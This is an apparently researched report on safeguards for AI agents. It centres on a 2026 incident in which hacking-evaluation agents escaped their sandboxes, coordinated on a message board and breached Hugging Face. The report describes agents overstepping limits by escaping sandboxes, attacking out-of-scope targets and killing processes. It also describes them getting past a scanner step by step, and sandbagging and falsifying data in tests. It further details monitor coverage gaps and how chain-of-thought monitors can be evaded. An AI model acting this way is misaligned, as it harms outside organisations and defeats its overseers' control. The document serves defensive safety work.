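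However, a capability test does not require a developer to remove every safeguard. A monitor that only observes does not change what the agent can do, so it could have stayed on without affecting the measurement. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many frontier training runs and most internal coding work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it focused on these because it considered them the riskiest. By that standard, a hacking test with reduced refusals arguably should have been a top priority for monitoring.

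A developer can test whether an agent is able to attack an assigned target without making it willing to attack anything else. The developer could relax refusals for that target and keep or strengthen the instruction to leave everything else alone. This instruction might also make the agent hold back on the target. To check, the developer can run the same tasks with and without the instruction in a sealed environment, starting with models too weak to escape.

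The choice of tasks also affected the risk. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents seldom gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board. Removing the unsolved tasks would have been easy, but those are the tasks that could show a new model is stronger than earlier ones. A better remedy is to let agents report that a task seems impossible and give them credit when they are right.

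CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. But some agents read the message board, described what was happening as unethical in their reasoning, and left. One agent noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Even if nearly all agents behave well, that gives little protection when they can share what they find. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox and posting it. The chance that none of them does is only about 6 in a million, and once one does, all the others can use it. The agents' failures had looked independent because their sandboxes were separate, but the message board allowed one agent's discovery to cause failures in the others.

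### Least privilege and isolated workloads

The procedure for an agent that runs code begins with least privilege, which means the agent receives only the files, tools and credentials its task requires and loses them when the task ends. Each workload needs its own login so that staff can tell agents apart in the records and cut one off without disturbing the rest. In July, OpenAI removed a login that many of its research workloads had shared for a service that supplied software packages.

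Least privilege takes staff time, because someone has to work out what each task needs. It can also backfire. OpenAI found that its models had learned in training to probe their surroundings, particularly when a tool they expected was missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to set a post on a practice website to a particular time, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time, and earned a reward. Developers who tighten permissions should therefore confirm that the task is still possible, and reward agents for stopping when it isn't. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases.

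Least privilege is failing if an agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it. A single denied request may be a mistake, but a long series of different attempts after a denial is a warning sign, even if they all fail.

The next step is to isolate each workload, so an agent that takes over its own sandbox gains access to nothing else. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. The sandbox and the cluster of machines that hosts it have separate network controls. OpenAI designed this setup assuming that an attacker may already control any one workload or service.

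Services shared by many sandboxes are part of the security boundary, even if they exist only for convenience. A flaw in one weakens every sandbox that uses it, even when the sandboxes seem independent. The safest option is to remove the service, as OpenAI did with its package service in these research environments. If agents can't work without it, the developer can give each group of workloads its own copy, with fewer functions and no outside connections.

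Isolation is disruptive for a company with many existing experiments. After the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on August 18. The company sensibly moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, since the pause would otherwise have delayed research meant to make such pauses unnecessary.

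The clearest sign that isolation has failed is when something from one run, such as a file, account or message, appears in another. The outage on July 4 showed that unexplained crashes of supporting services also deserve investigation as possible security incidents.

A sandbox that passed its tests last month may have a gap today because someone has since changed a setting elsewhere. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. The company is now building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. These attacking models need the same skills and the same relaxed refusals as the ones in ExploitGym, so they need at least as much containment as the systems they test.

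### Training without live internet access

Keeping a model off the live internet during training protects outsiders from its mistakes. It also improves the training, since a model that can look up answers may learn to do that instead of solving the problem. Developers can instead provide a stored copy of selected web pages. At OpenAI, high-risk workloads can access web pages only through a stored copy like this, while other research workloads may fetch live pages if staff approve the specific case.

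Using stored pages makes training less realistic, because the model gets no practice with sites that change, time out or ask for a login. Some tasks also become impossible without anyone noticing. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. Instead of stopping, the agent tried to reach the internet but failed. Before training starts, an automated check can remove or repair tasks that refer to pages missing from the stored copy.

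Any connection to a destination outside the approved list shows that the restriction has failed. Network records can miss connections, so the developer should have a second source of evidence. For example, the developer could ask the model a few questions whose answers appear only on a live web page that the developer controls. If the model starts answering correctly, that shows it has been online.

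### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Many safeguards for agents judge one action at a time and either allow it, block it, or ask the user. This works poorly for an agent that runs for days, because a series of permitted steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI met this problem before the Hugging Face incident, with a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some OpenAI employees began using it. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and then also published them on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model, and it got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. Earlier models would have given up in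 such situations. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed any of this behavior.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which earlier training had neglected. It also added a monitor that checks the agent's whole course of action and can pause the session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity and restored limited access.

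Some of those misses look less minor given what the agent was trying to do. In one, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out. Severity ratings based on the result will understate the risk from an agent whose harmful action happened to fail.

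Monitoring whole sequences takes more compute than checking single actions, because the monitor has to process much more text. An early version also interrupts people too often. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced the unnecessary interruptions. The monitor is failing if employees notice problems before the monitor flags them, or if it flags individual actions but never the plan they belong to.

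Even an excellent monitor does nothing about work that it does not cover. If it covers a share c of an agent's harmful attempts and misses a share m of those, the total share missed is:

total missed = (1 − c) + c × m

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic was unmonitored, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring between July 21 and August 11. They found that about 10% of the internal Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts at misbehavior in the traffic it reviews, and attempts are spread evenly across all traffic, about 5% of attempts go undetected using the March figure and 14.5% using the later one. Attempts may not be spread evenly, because an agent that learns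 which work goes unreviewed can misbehave there.

The testers examined the system before OpenAI expanded it, and the company could withhold details it considered confidential. OpenAI says that it has fixed most of the weaknesses and that one repair was still under way in late October. For the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident, c was zero, so the quality of the monitors made no difference.

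### OpenAI's monitoring system, stage by stage

The expanded system uses little computing power on most activity and much more on the small part that looks suspicious. OpenAI outlined it in August and described it more fully on October 29.

The first stage uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes many false alarms. It also sends the second stage a random 5% of the traffic the probes do not flag, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. NDTV Profit notes that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the second stage.

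In the second stage, a language model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests. For frontier training and internal Codex work, this review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving toward reviews at least every 30 minutes, which would matter most for an agent that works for hours without finishing a turn.

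In the third stage, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to check what happened. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for events that require someone to intervene, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator looks for behavior that researchers should study even if it is not urgent.

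For sensitive work, a fourth stage compares the agent's record with network logs, other system data and past incidents. This is probably the most valuable addition, because the evidence comes from outside the agent's conversation. An agent that leaves something out of its reasoning may mislead all of the first three stages, but a network log can show a connection that the agent omitted. The comparison fails if the agent can alter the logs, so they should be kept on a system it cannot write to.

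If the evidence still looks serious, the system alerts people. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flagged concerning activity. By October, where paging was switched on, high-priority alerts typically reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate how many serious events the probes miss. If the reviewing model finds three serious events in the 5% sample, OpenAI can estimate that the probes missed about 60. The sample is poor at catching individual events, though, because each event the probes miss has only a 5% chance of selection. Even with ten such events, there is only a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one. The estimate will be too low if the reviewing model overlooks the same events as the probes.

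OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The company does not plan to bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose that reviewing a piece of work takes half as much computing power as producing it, and that the probes flag 10% of the work. If the reviewing model reads the flagged work and 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of the total, which takes about 7% as much computing power as producing all the work. Without the probes, the model would review everything, and that figure would be 50%.

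Cheaper reviewing models would reduce the bill but would probably catch less misbehavior. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the related models Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol, which exaggerates the gap. OpenAI has not published the detection rates, so outsiders know roughly what the system costs but not what share of misbehavior it catches.

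The system has two other limitations. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged so that the model does not learn to hide from the monitor. The model may therefore still earn a reward for the flagged behavior, and someone has to fix the task that rewards it. The version for outside customers does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation where the product supports this and alert a business customer's own security team, so a customer without such a team gets much less protection.

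### A response team and a tested way to stop

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, the staff who receive the page should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27, the on-call staff had in effect followed the opposite rule, letting the test continue because nothing proved that they had to stop it.

A rough calculation supports the new rule. Suppose an unnecessary pause delays training by an hour and a missed escape delays it by two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in August. Two weeks is 336 hours, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds one in 337, or about 0.3%. Counting the damage to a company like Hugging Face would lower the threshold.

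Responders could take 45 minutes to act, with 15 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision. On July 11, Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after they were first exposed. An alert at the moment of the breach would be too late, so it has to come when the agent leaves its sandbox.

A response team costs money and disrupts its members' sleep, and people who are repeatedly woken by false alarms will start to dismiss alerts. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. OpenAI limits paging for other traffic to working hours and has switched it off for internal Codex use. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours. The Hugging Face breach lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, and the alert that ended the incident came on a Sunday. The breach arose from an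 evaluation, and under the policy Diario TI describes, an alert from an evaluation would not page anyone at night or on a weekend.

Automatically pausing the affected work after a critical alert would help. Some critical alerts can already trigger a pause, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard is ready, OpenAI can schedule its most dangerous tests for hours when responders are at work.

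Anyone who reviews old alerts can easily find signs of a failing response. These include alerts that staff closed without a written reason, similar alerts from the same project over several weeks, and teams that each knew only part of what was happening. Before the July breach, OpenAI had repeated warnings, and knowledge of the problem was split across teams. The company is now specifying which teams must respond to signs of misalignment, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it.

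The team also needs a working stop command, and it can only confirm that the command works by testing it. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another copy and shut that down too. A developer can avoid missing copies by keeping a current list of every copy of a model and every job that uses it. OpenAI is building tools to halt work across the company by type of workload, agent or evaluation.

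Staff can test the shutdown procedure by starting a harmless run that resembles the dangerous ones, ordering it to stop without warning the researchers, and timing how long the last process takes to end. Some work is lost in each drill. The drill fails if anything is still running afterward or if an automatic scheduler restarts the job.

The stop command and the monitors must also be out of the agent's reach. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with enough access could use such credentials to interfere with the system monitoring it, so these credentials belong in a separate store under separate administrators.

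### A replayed escape and a live one

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behavior from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. The company believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

The replay shows that the new system can recognize this kind of behavior, which is a minimum requirement. It is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of the same kind of behavior. The agents in the recording were also unusually open in their reasoning about what they were doing. A model like Astra, whose reasoning is less informative, might be harder to monitor.

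One success is weak evidence about a monitor's detection rate, because a monitor that catches only half of all escapes would still pass a single trial half the time. The replay also could not test how people respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff received one two weeks before the real breach and let the run continue.

The September 20 incident, in which a model in training got online despite network isolation, is better evidence because nobody planned it. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped frontier reinforcement learning and strengthened its containment. In July, the alert that led staff to stop the runs came ten days after the escape from the sandbox.

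The September incident also shows why a developer needs both isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had spent two months rebuilding its isolation, but the isolation failed again. This time the monitoring worked, and staff acted on the alert.

But frontier training gets OpenAI's most thorough monitoring, with staff paged at all hours, so this success may not extend to employees' coding agents. The public also hears mainly about the escapes that monitors catch, so the public record is poor evidence of how many they miss.

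OpenAI paused the long-running model after problems in limited use by its own staff, when it could still withdraw access easily. It responded to the first bad behavior instead of waiting for serious damage, and it changed the model, the tests and the monitoring before restoring access. With ExploitGym in early July, by contrast, it repaired the damaged service and restarted the evaluations within days, without understanding why the agents had attacked the service.

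### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

A METR evaluator who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March found agent activity that the company's internal monitoring did not cover. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

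These measures cover the two activities that caused OpenAI's trouble: testing models' ability to hack and training them with reinforcement learning. Both companies paused some of this work while they improved their safeguards, which suggests that neither trusted monitoring alone to make it safe. A pause delays research, including safety research, and does not affect models already in use elsewhere in the company. Its advantage is that it does not depend on a flawless sandbox, an informative chain of thought, or a quick decision by someone on call.

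## Testing the safeguards together

Safeguards that do well in separate tests can still work poorly together. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July 2026, but even a thorough sandbox test cannot show whether the sandbox is monitored or whether staff will stop a run after an alert.

Safeguards should be tested together because they may all miss the same attempts to cause harm, and because harm can arise in the connections between parts that work well individually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have to assess agents as whole systems. It cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's data, in which an incoming email could expose sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. Testers who only checked Copilot's answers to its users would probably have missed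 it.

One safeguard can also change the evidence another relies on. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy service and had a monitor read only Astra's chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack when nobody had told Astra about it. When Astra received a message about the monitor that didn't ask it to hide anything, it wrote less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A monitor that read the full record, including Astra's actions, still caught them all. A developer who tested the chain-of-thought monitor only without telling Astra about it would have missed this weakness.

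### A test plan

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI developers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) proposes five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The list of safeguards should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time, such as a process for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. AISI wants outsiders to gather the evidence or at least assess it.

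For a combination of safeguards, a developer could gather the evidence in this order:

1. State a claim that a test could refute. "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague. "A person with an ordinary account and a week of full-time effort cannot get usable instructions for growing a listed pathogen" is specific enough.
2. Test each layer alone, which is the cheapest way to find its faults.
3. Run the same attempts through all the layers with their production settings, and check that alerts reach someone who acts on them.
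4. Switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attempts to find out what each layer adds.
5. Give skilled testers the full system and enough time to change their approach after each failure.

Tests of single layers remain useful because a success by the full system does not show which layer was responsible. But developers should clearly label these tests as covering only one layer. For example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the main model without the production classifiers, and it states that the results measure only one layer.

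Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) therefore describes how to test components separately and combine the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. For example, one team could measure how long experts need to get past the filters, and another could measure how quickly the provider closes the accounts of people who try. The second team would need to use traffic from experts who had already adapted to the filters, because testing with crude attacks would probably overestimate how quickly the provider notices a skilled attacker.

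### The conditional miss rate

To combine the results for two layers, a developer needs to know how often the second misses what the first has already missed. This is the second layer's conditional miss rate:

P(second misses | first misses) = attempts that both miss / attempts that the first misses

The combined miss rate equals the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first layer missed, whether or not the layers fail independently.

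Suppose testers stage 2,000 harmful actions by a coding agent. A reviewing model checks each action before it runs, and a monitor reads the record afterward. The testers note what both would have decided in every case, with these invented results:

| | Monitor catches it | Monitor misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks it | 1,768 | 32 | 1,800 |
| Reviewer allows it | 152 | 48 | 200 |
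| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

The reviewer misses 200 of the 2,000 actions, or 10%, and the monitor misses 80, or 4%. Both miss the same 48 actions, whereas multiplying their miss rates would predict only eight, or 0.4%. The monitor misses 24% of the actions that the reviewer misses, six times its stand-alone rate. Most of the actions the reviewer misses are subtle, which makes them hard for the monitor to catch too.

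The conditional rate is also less certain than the stand-alone rate because it comes from only 200 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 30%. If the reviewer had missed only 1% of the actions, the testers would have had just 20 cases to test the monitor on. They can save effort by collecting actions they know the reviewer allows and testing the monitor on those, as long as the collection covers more than one or two tricks.

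To fill in the top row of the table, the testers have to let the monitor judge actions that the reviewer would have blocked. They can do this in a sealed environment by recording the reviewer's decisions without enforcing them. But an agent that is actually blocked may try something else, so the testers should also run some attempts with blocking on.

### Switching off one layer at a time

The same table shows what each layer adds. With both layers on, 48 harmful actions get through. That number rises to 200 without the monitor and to 80 without the reviewer. The reviewer blocks 1,800 actions when used alone, but the monitor would have missed only 32 of them.

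The developer may still need the reviewer, because it stops an action before it happens, while the monitor may raise an alert only after the agent has deleted the files. Testers should therefore record whether each layer responded and how much damage the agent could have done before the response.

Switching off single layers can also make valuable layers look useless. Suppose two classifiers catch the same 95% of attempts. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets everything through. Testers can find this by also switching off layers in pairs. Five layers can be on or off in 32 combinations, but testers who record every layer's decision can calculate many of the results from one set of attempts. They still need separate runs for any layer that changes how the model behaves, such as a monitor that the model has been told about.

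OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A developer who relied on the result for Sol would greatly overestimate how much the policy helps with Astra. Developers therefore need to measure existing safeguards again with each new model.

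### What zero failures can prove

Testers often report that nothing got through. How much this proves depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3 / n

To support a claim that no more than one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. A single success among 3,000 attempts raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the developer would then need about 4,700 attempts in total, with no further successes, to support the original claim. If the developer instead fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

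The attempts must also be independent. If testers reword 100 requests 30 times each, they have made 3,000 attempts but may have learned little more than they would from 100 independent attempts, for which the bound is 3%.

A test that detects no failures may also have missed some. If the detector catches a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a search of more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automated monitor found no case where a model's written reasoning revealed an intention to sandbag. The upper bound on the rate of sandbagging is about 0.1% if the monitor would have caught every case, and about 1.1% if it would have caught one in ten. AISI accepts that models could have been sandbagging in ways its monitors cannot detect.

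An upper bound on a model's failure rate may not hold when the task changes slightly. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave the model Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times the bound.

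The bound doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, because it applies only to attempts drawn at random from the same source as the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on the last. If one in 100,000 kinds of request gets past every layer, testers who make 3,000 random attempts have only a 3% chance of finding it. Researchers have found that layered filters are weaker against testers who target each layer in turn.

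OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation. It gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the defense as successful only if every attempt fails. OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training, so the model could not simply have learned to resist them. The results still depend on how good the attackers are, so developers also need skilled people to attack the full system.

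### Expert effort as a measure

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, which required a new attack. Both attacks got answers to requests about biological misuse. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

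The improvement was uneven. AISI's Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes the progress mainly to the effort companies put into their defenses. A developer therefore can't use a result for biology as evidence about hacking, or assume that a more capable model will be much harder to jailbreak.

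Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are and which tools they have. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice who finds a published attack may need only minutes. Seven hours is the time needed for the first successful attack, so how quickly the developer discovers and fixes it may matter more than how long it took to develop.

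Better attack tools can also make the figures obsolete. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 2025 figures show that defenses had improved against the methods of that time, but they are a poor guide to how hard an attack is today.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so no real system was at risk. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched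 off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

The result depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

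The test measured how often the model attempts harm in one unusual situation, before the classifiers can intervene, not how often the deployed system lets that harm through. To estimate the second rate, OpenAI would need to know what share of the harmful attempts in these same runs the classifiers miss. If they missed 5%, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5%, and if they missed 30%, it would be nearly 9%. OpenAI could get a first estimate by running the classifiers on AISI's transcripts, although an agent blocked early in a run might change course.

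The test is more directly relevant to people who use Astra without classifiers, including evaluators. In a real test in July 2026, AISI gave seven models live internet access and switched off their developers' cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do. Agents then took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. OpenAI says two of these 19 events involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The behavior in the simulation is therefore not just a product of artificial conditions.

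Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed nearby a vulnerable service they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol, perhaps partly because AISI's rate counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. A developer that ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is more likely to stay within its assignment.

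### Models that recognize tests

A model that realizes it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at its highest setting. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment.

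Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think that nothing real is at stake. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much less worrying. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, and a model that acts on such a mistake could do real damage.

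These rates count only what a model writes down, so the true rates may be higher, particularly for a model like Astra that often writes little. Removing obvious clues may not help much either. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organization by name and identified one of its human operators.

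Models can also sandbag tests of dangerous capabilities by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning recognized fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. Still, it means a developer could not count on noticing if a model sandbagged on its own.

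### Real incidents, replays and limited deployment

Testers can make a test more realistic by building it from past events. OpenAI based its test with the vulnerable service on the Hugging Face incident, and AISI based its simulation on real supply-chain attacks by models. OpenAI also found that improving its long-running model's results on tests built from the model's earlier problems made it safer in actual use.

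Tests like these can mislead because they cover only the failures someone noticed. Once a developer trains a model to pass them, a good score may show only that the model learned those cases. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the vulnerable-service test, which makes Astra's perfect score more meaningful. Public accounts of an incident may still enter a later model's training data and help that model recognize the test. A developer can reduce both problems by keeping some incidents out of training and changing their details before using them as tests.

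A replay puts a new model or new safeguards into a recorded situation. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks by keeping each earlier conversation unchanged and having the new model produce the final turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from a pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean Sol could not tell them apart, so the replays were fairly realistic. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which Astra or Sol mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so recognition that the models stated openly does not explain Astra's better result.

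A replay may fail to reproduce the original problem because, according to OpenAI, models behave partly at random and the reconstruction of the environment is imperfect. If a model misbehaves in a certain situation 20% of the time, a single replay with a new safeguard has an 80% chance of going well even if the safeguard does nothing. Testers would need 14 replays to bring the chance of all of them going well below 5%. They should also run replays with the old safeguards, because if the problem no longer appears there either, the test cannot show that the new ones work.

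Replays also start from situations that earlier models got into, which a new model may rarely reach. The new model may also get into situations that no record contains. Replaying recorded actions to test a monitor, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face incident, avoids the randomness but gives the agent no chance to react to the monitor.

Deploying a model to a small, monitored group avoids many of these problems because the tasks and their consequences are real. OpenAI discovered the problems with its long-running model through such a deployment. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

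A small trial with no serious alerts can create false confidence. Suppose a trial covers 5,000 sessions, the monitor raises no serious alert, and it would catch half of all serious events. The upper bound on the rate of serious events is 3/(5,000 × 0.5), or 0.12% of sessions. If customers then run 10 million sessions, the trial result is consistent with up to 12,000 serious events. The share of events the monitor catches is also uncertain, so testers should keep staging harmful actions during the trial to measure it.

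The people in the trial may also differ from later users. Employees know the product and have little reason to attack it, so a trial among them provides evidence about accidents and misalignment but very little about misuse. Before wider release, the developer needs outside testers who try to cause harm, and its first customers should include people who do similar work to later users.

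## Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Whether safeguards are enough depends on what the AI system does as well as on test results. A monitor that misses 5% of staged attacks may be good enough for an agent that sorts email but far too weak for one that is learning to break into computers. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to help make this kind of judgment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

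*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as deployment, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone must still decide how much risk is unacceptable. If the people who write the case also choose the limit, they may be tempted to choose one that their results already meet. The limit should therefore be set before the results are known, preferably by someone else.

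### The parts of a safety case

The top claim specifies a system, a use, a period and a limit on harm. The developer supports it with a claim for each layer of protection, and supports each of those claims with evidence. A critic can then dispute a particular step, such as the claim that the staged attacks were hard enough.

Separate claims about each layer do not establish the overall claim that the safeguards are enough, because the layers may fail on the same attempts. The developer also needs a claim about how the layers fail together. Two kinds of evidence support it: conditional miss rates, which measure how often one layer misses attempts that another layer has missed, and a search for single events that would disable several layers at once.

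A safety case also needs to state when it stops being valid. Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that justification. For a training run, these changes might include a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox software or a sudden improvement in the model's hacking ability.

### A short case for a training run

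Suppose a developer wants to train an agent by reinforcement learning in a sealed research cluster. The top claim is that the agent has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking into another organization's systems during the run. The table gives the supporting claims, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the model makes an average of no more than two serious attempts per run to leave its sandbox | Records of earlier runs, tests of saved versions of the model | The model recognizes the tests, or the new tasks tempt it more |
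| Containment: no more than 0.5% of attempts succeed | 600 varied attempts by the developer's strongest models, all unsuccessful | Someone changes a network setting after the tests |
| Monitoring and response: staff stop at least 95% of escapes before the agent harms anyone outside | 60 staged escapes, all stopped in time | The model's reasoning becomes less informative, or nobody is on call |
| Joint failure: the chance that a single event defeats both containment and monitoring during the run is at most one in 2,000 | Separate administrators, logs that the agent cannot alter, a search for shared causes | The layers share an account or service that nobody listed |

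Let k be the expected number of attempts, e the share that escape, m the share of escapes that staff fail to stop in time, and u the probability of an event that defeats both layers. Then:

P(break-in) ≤ k·e·m + u

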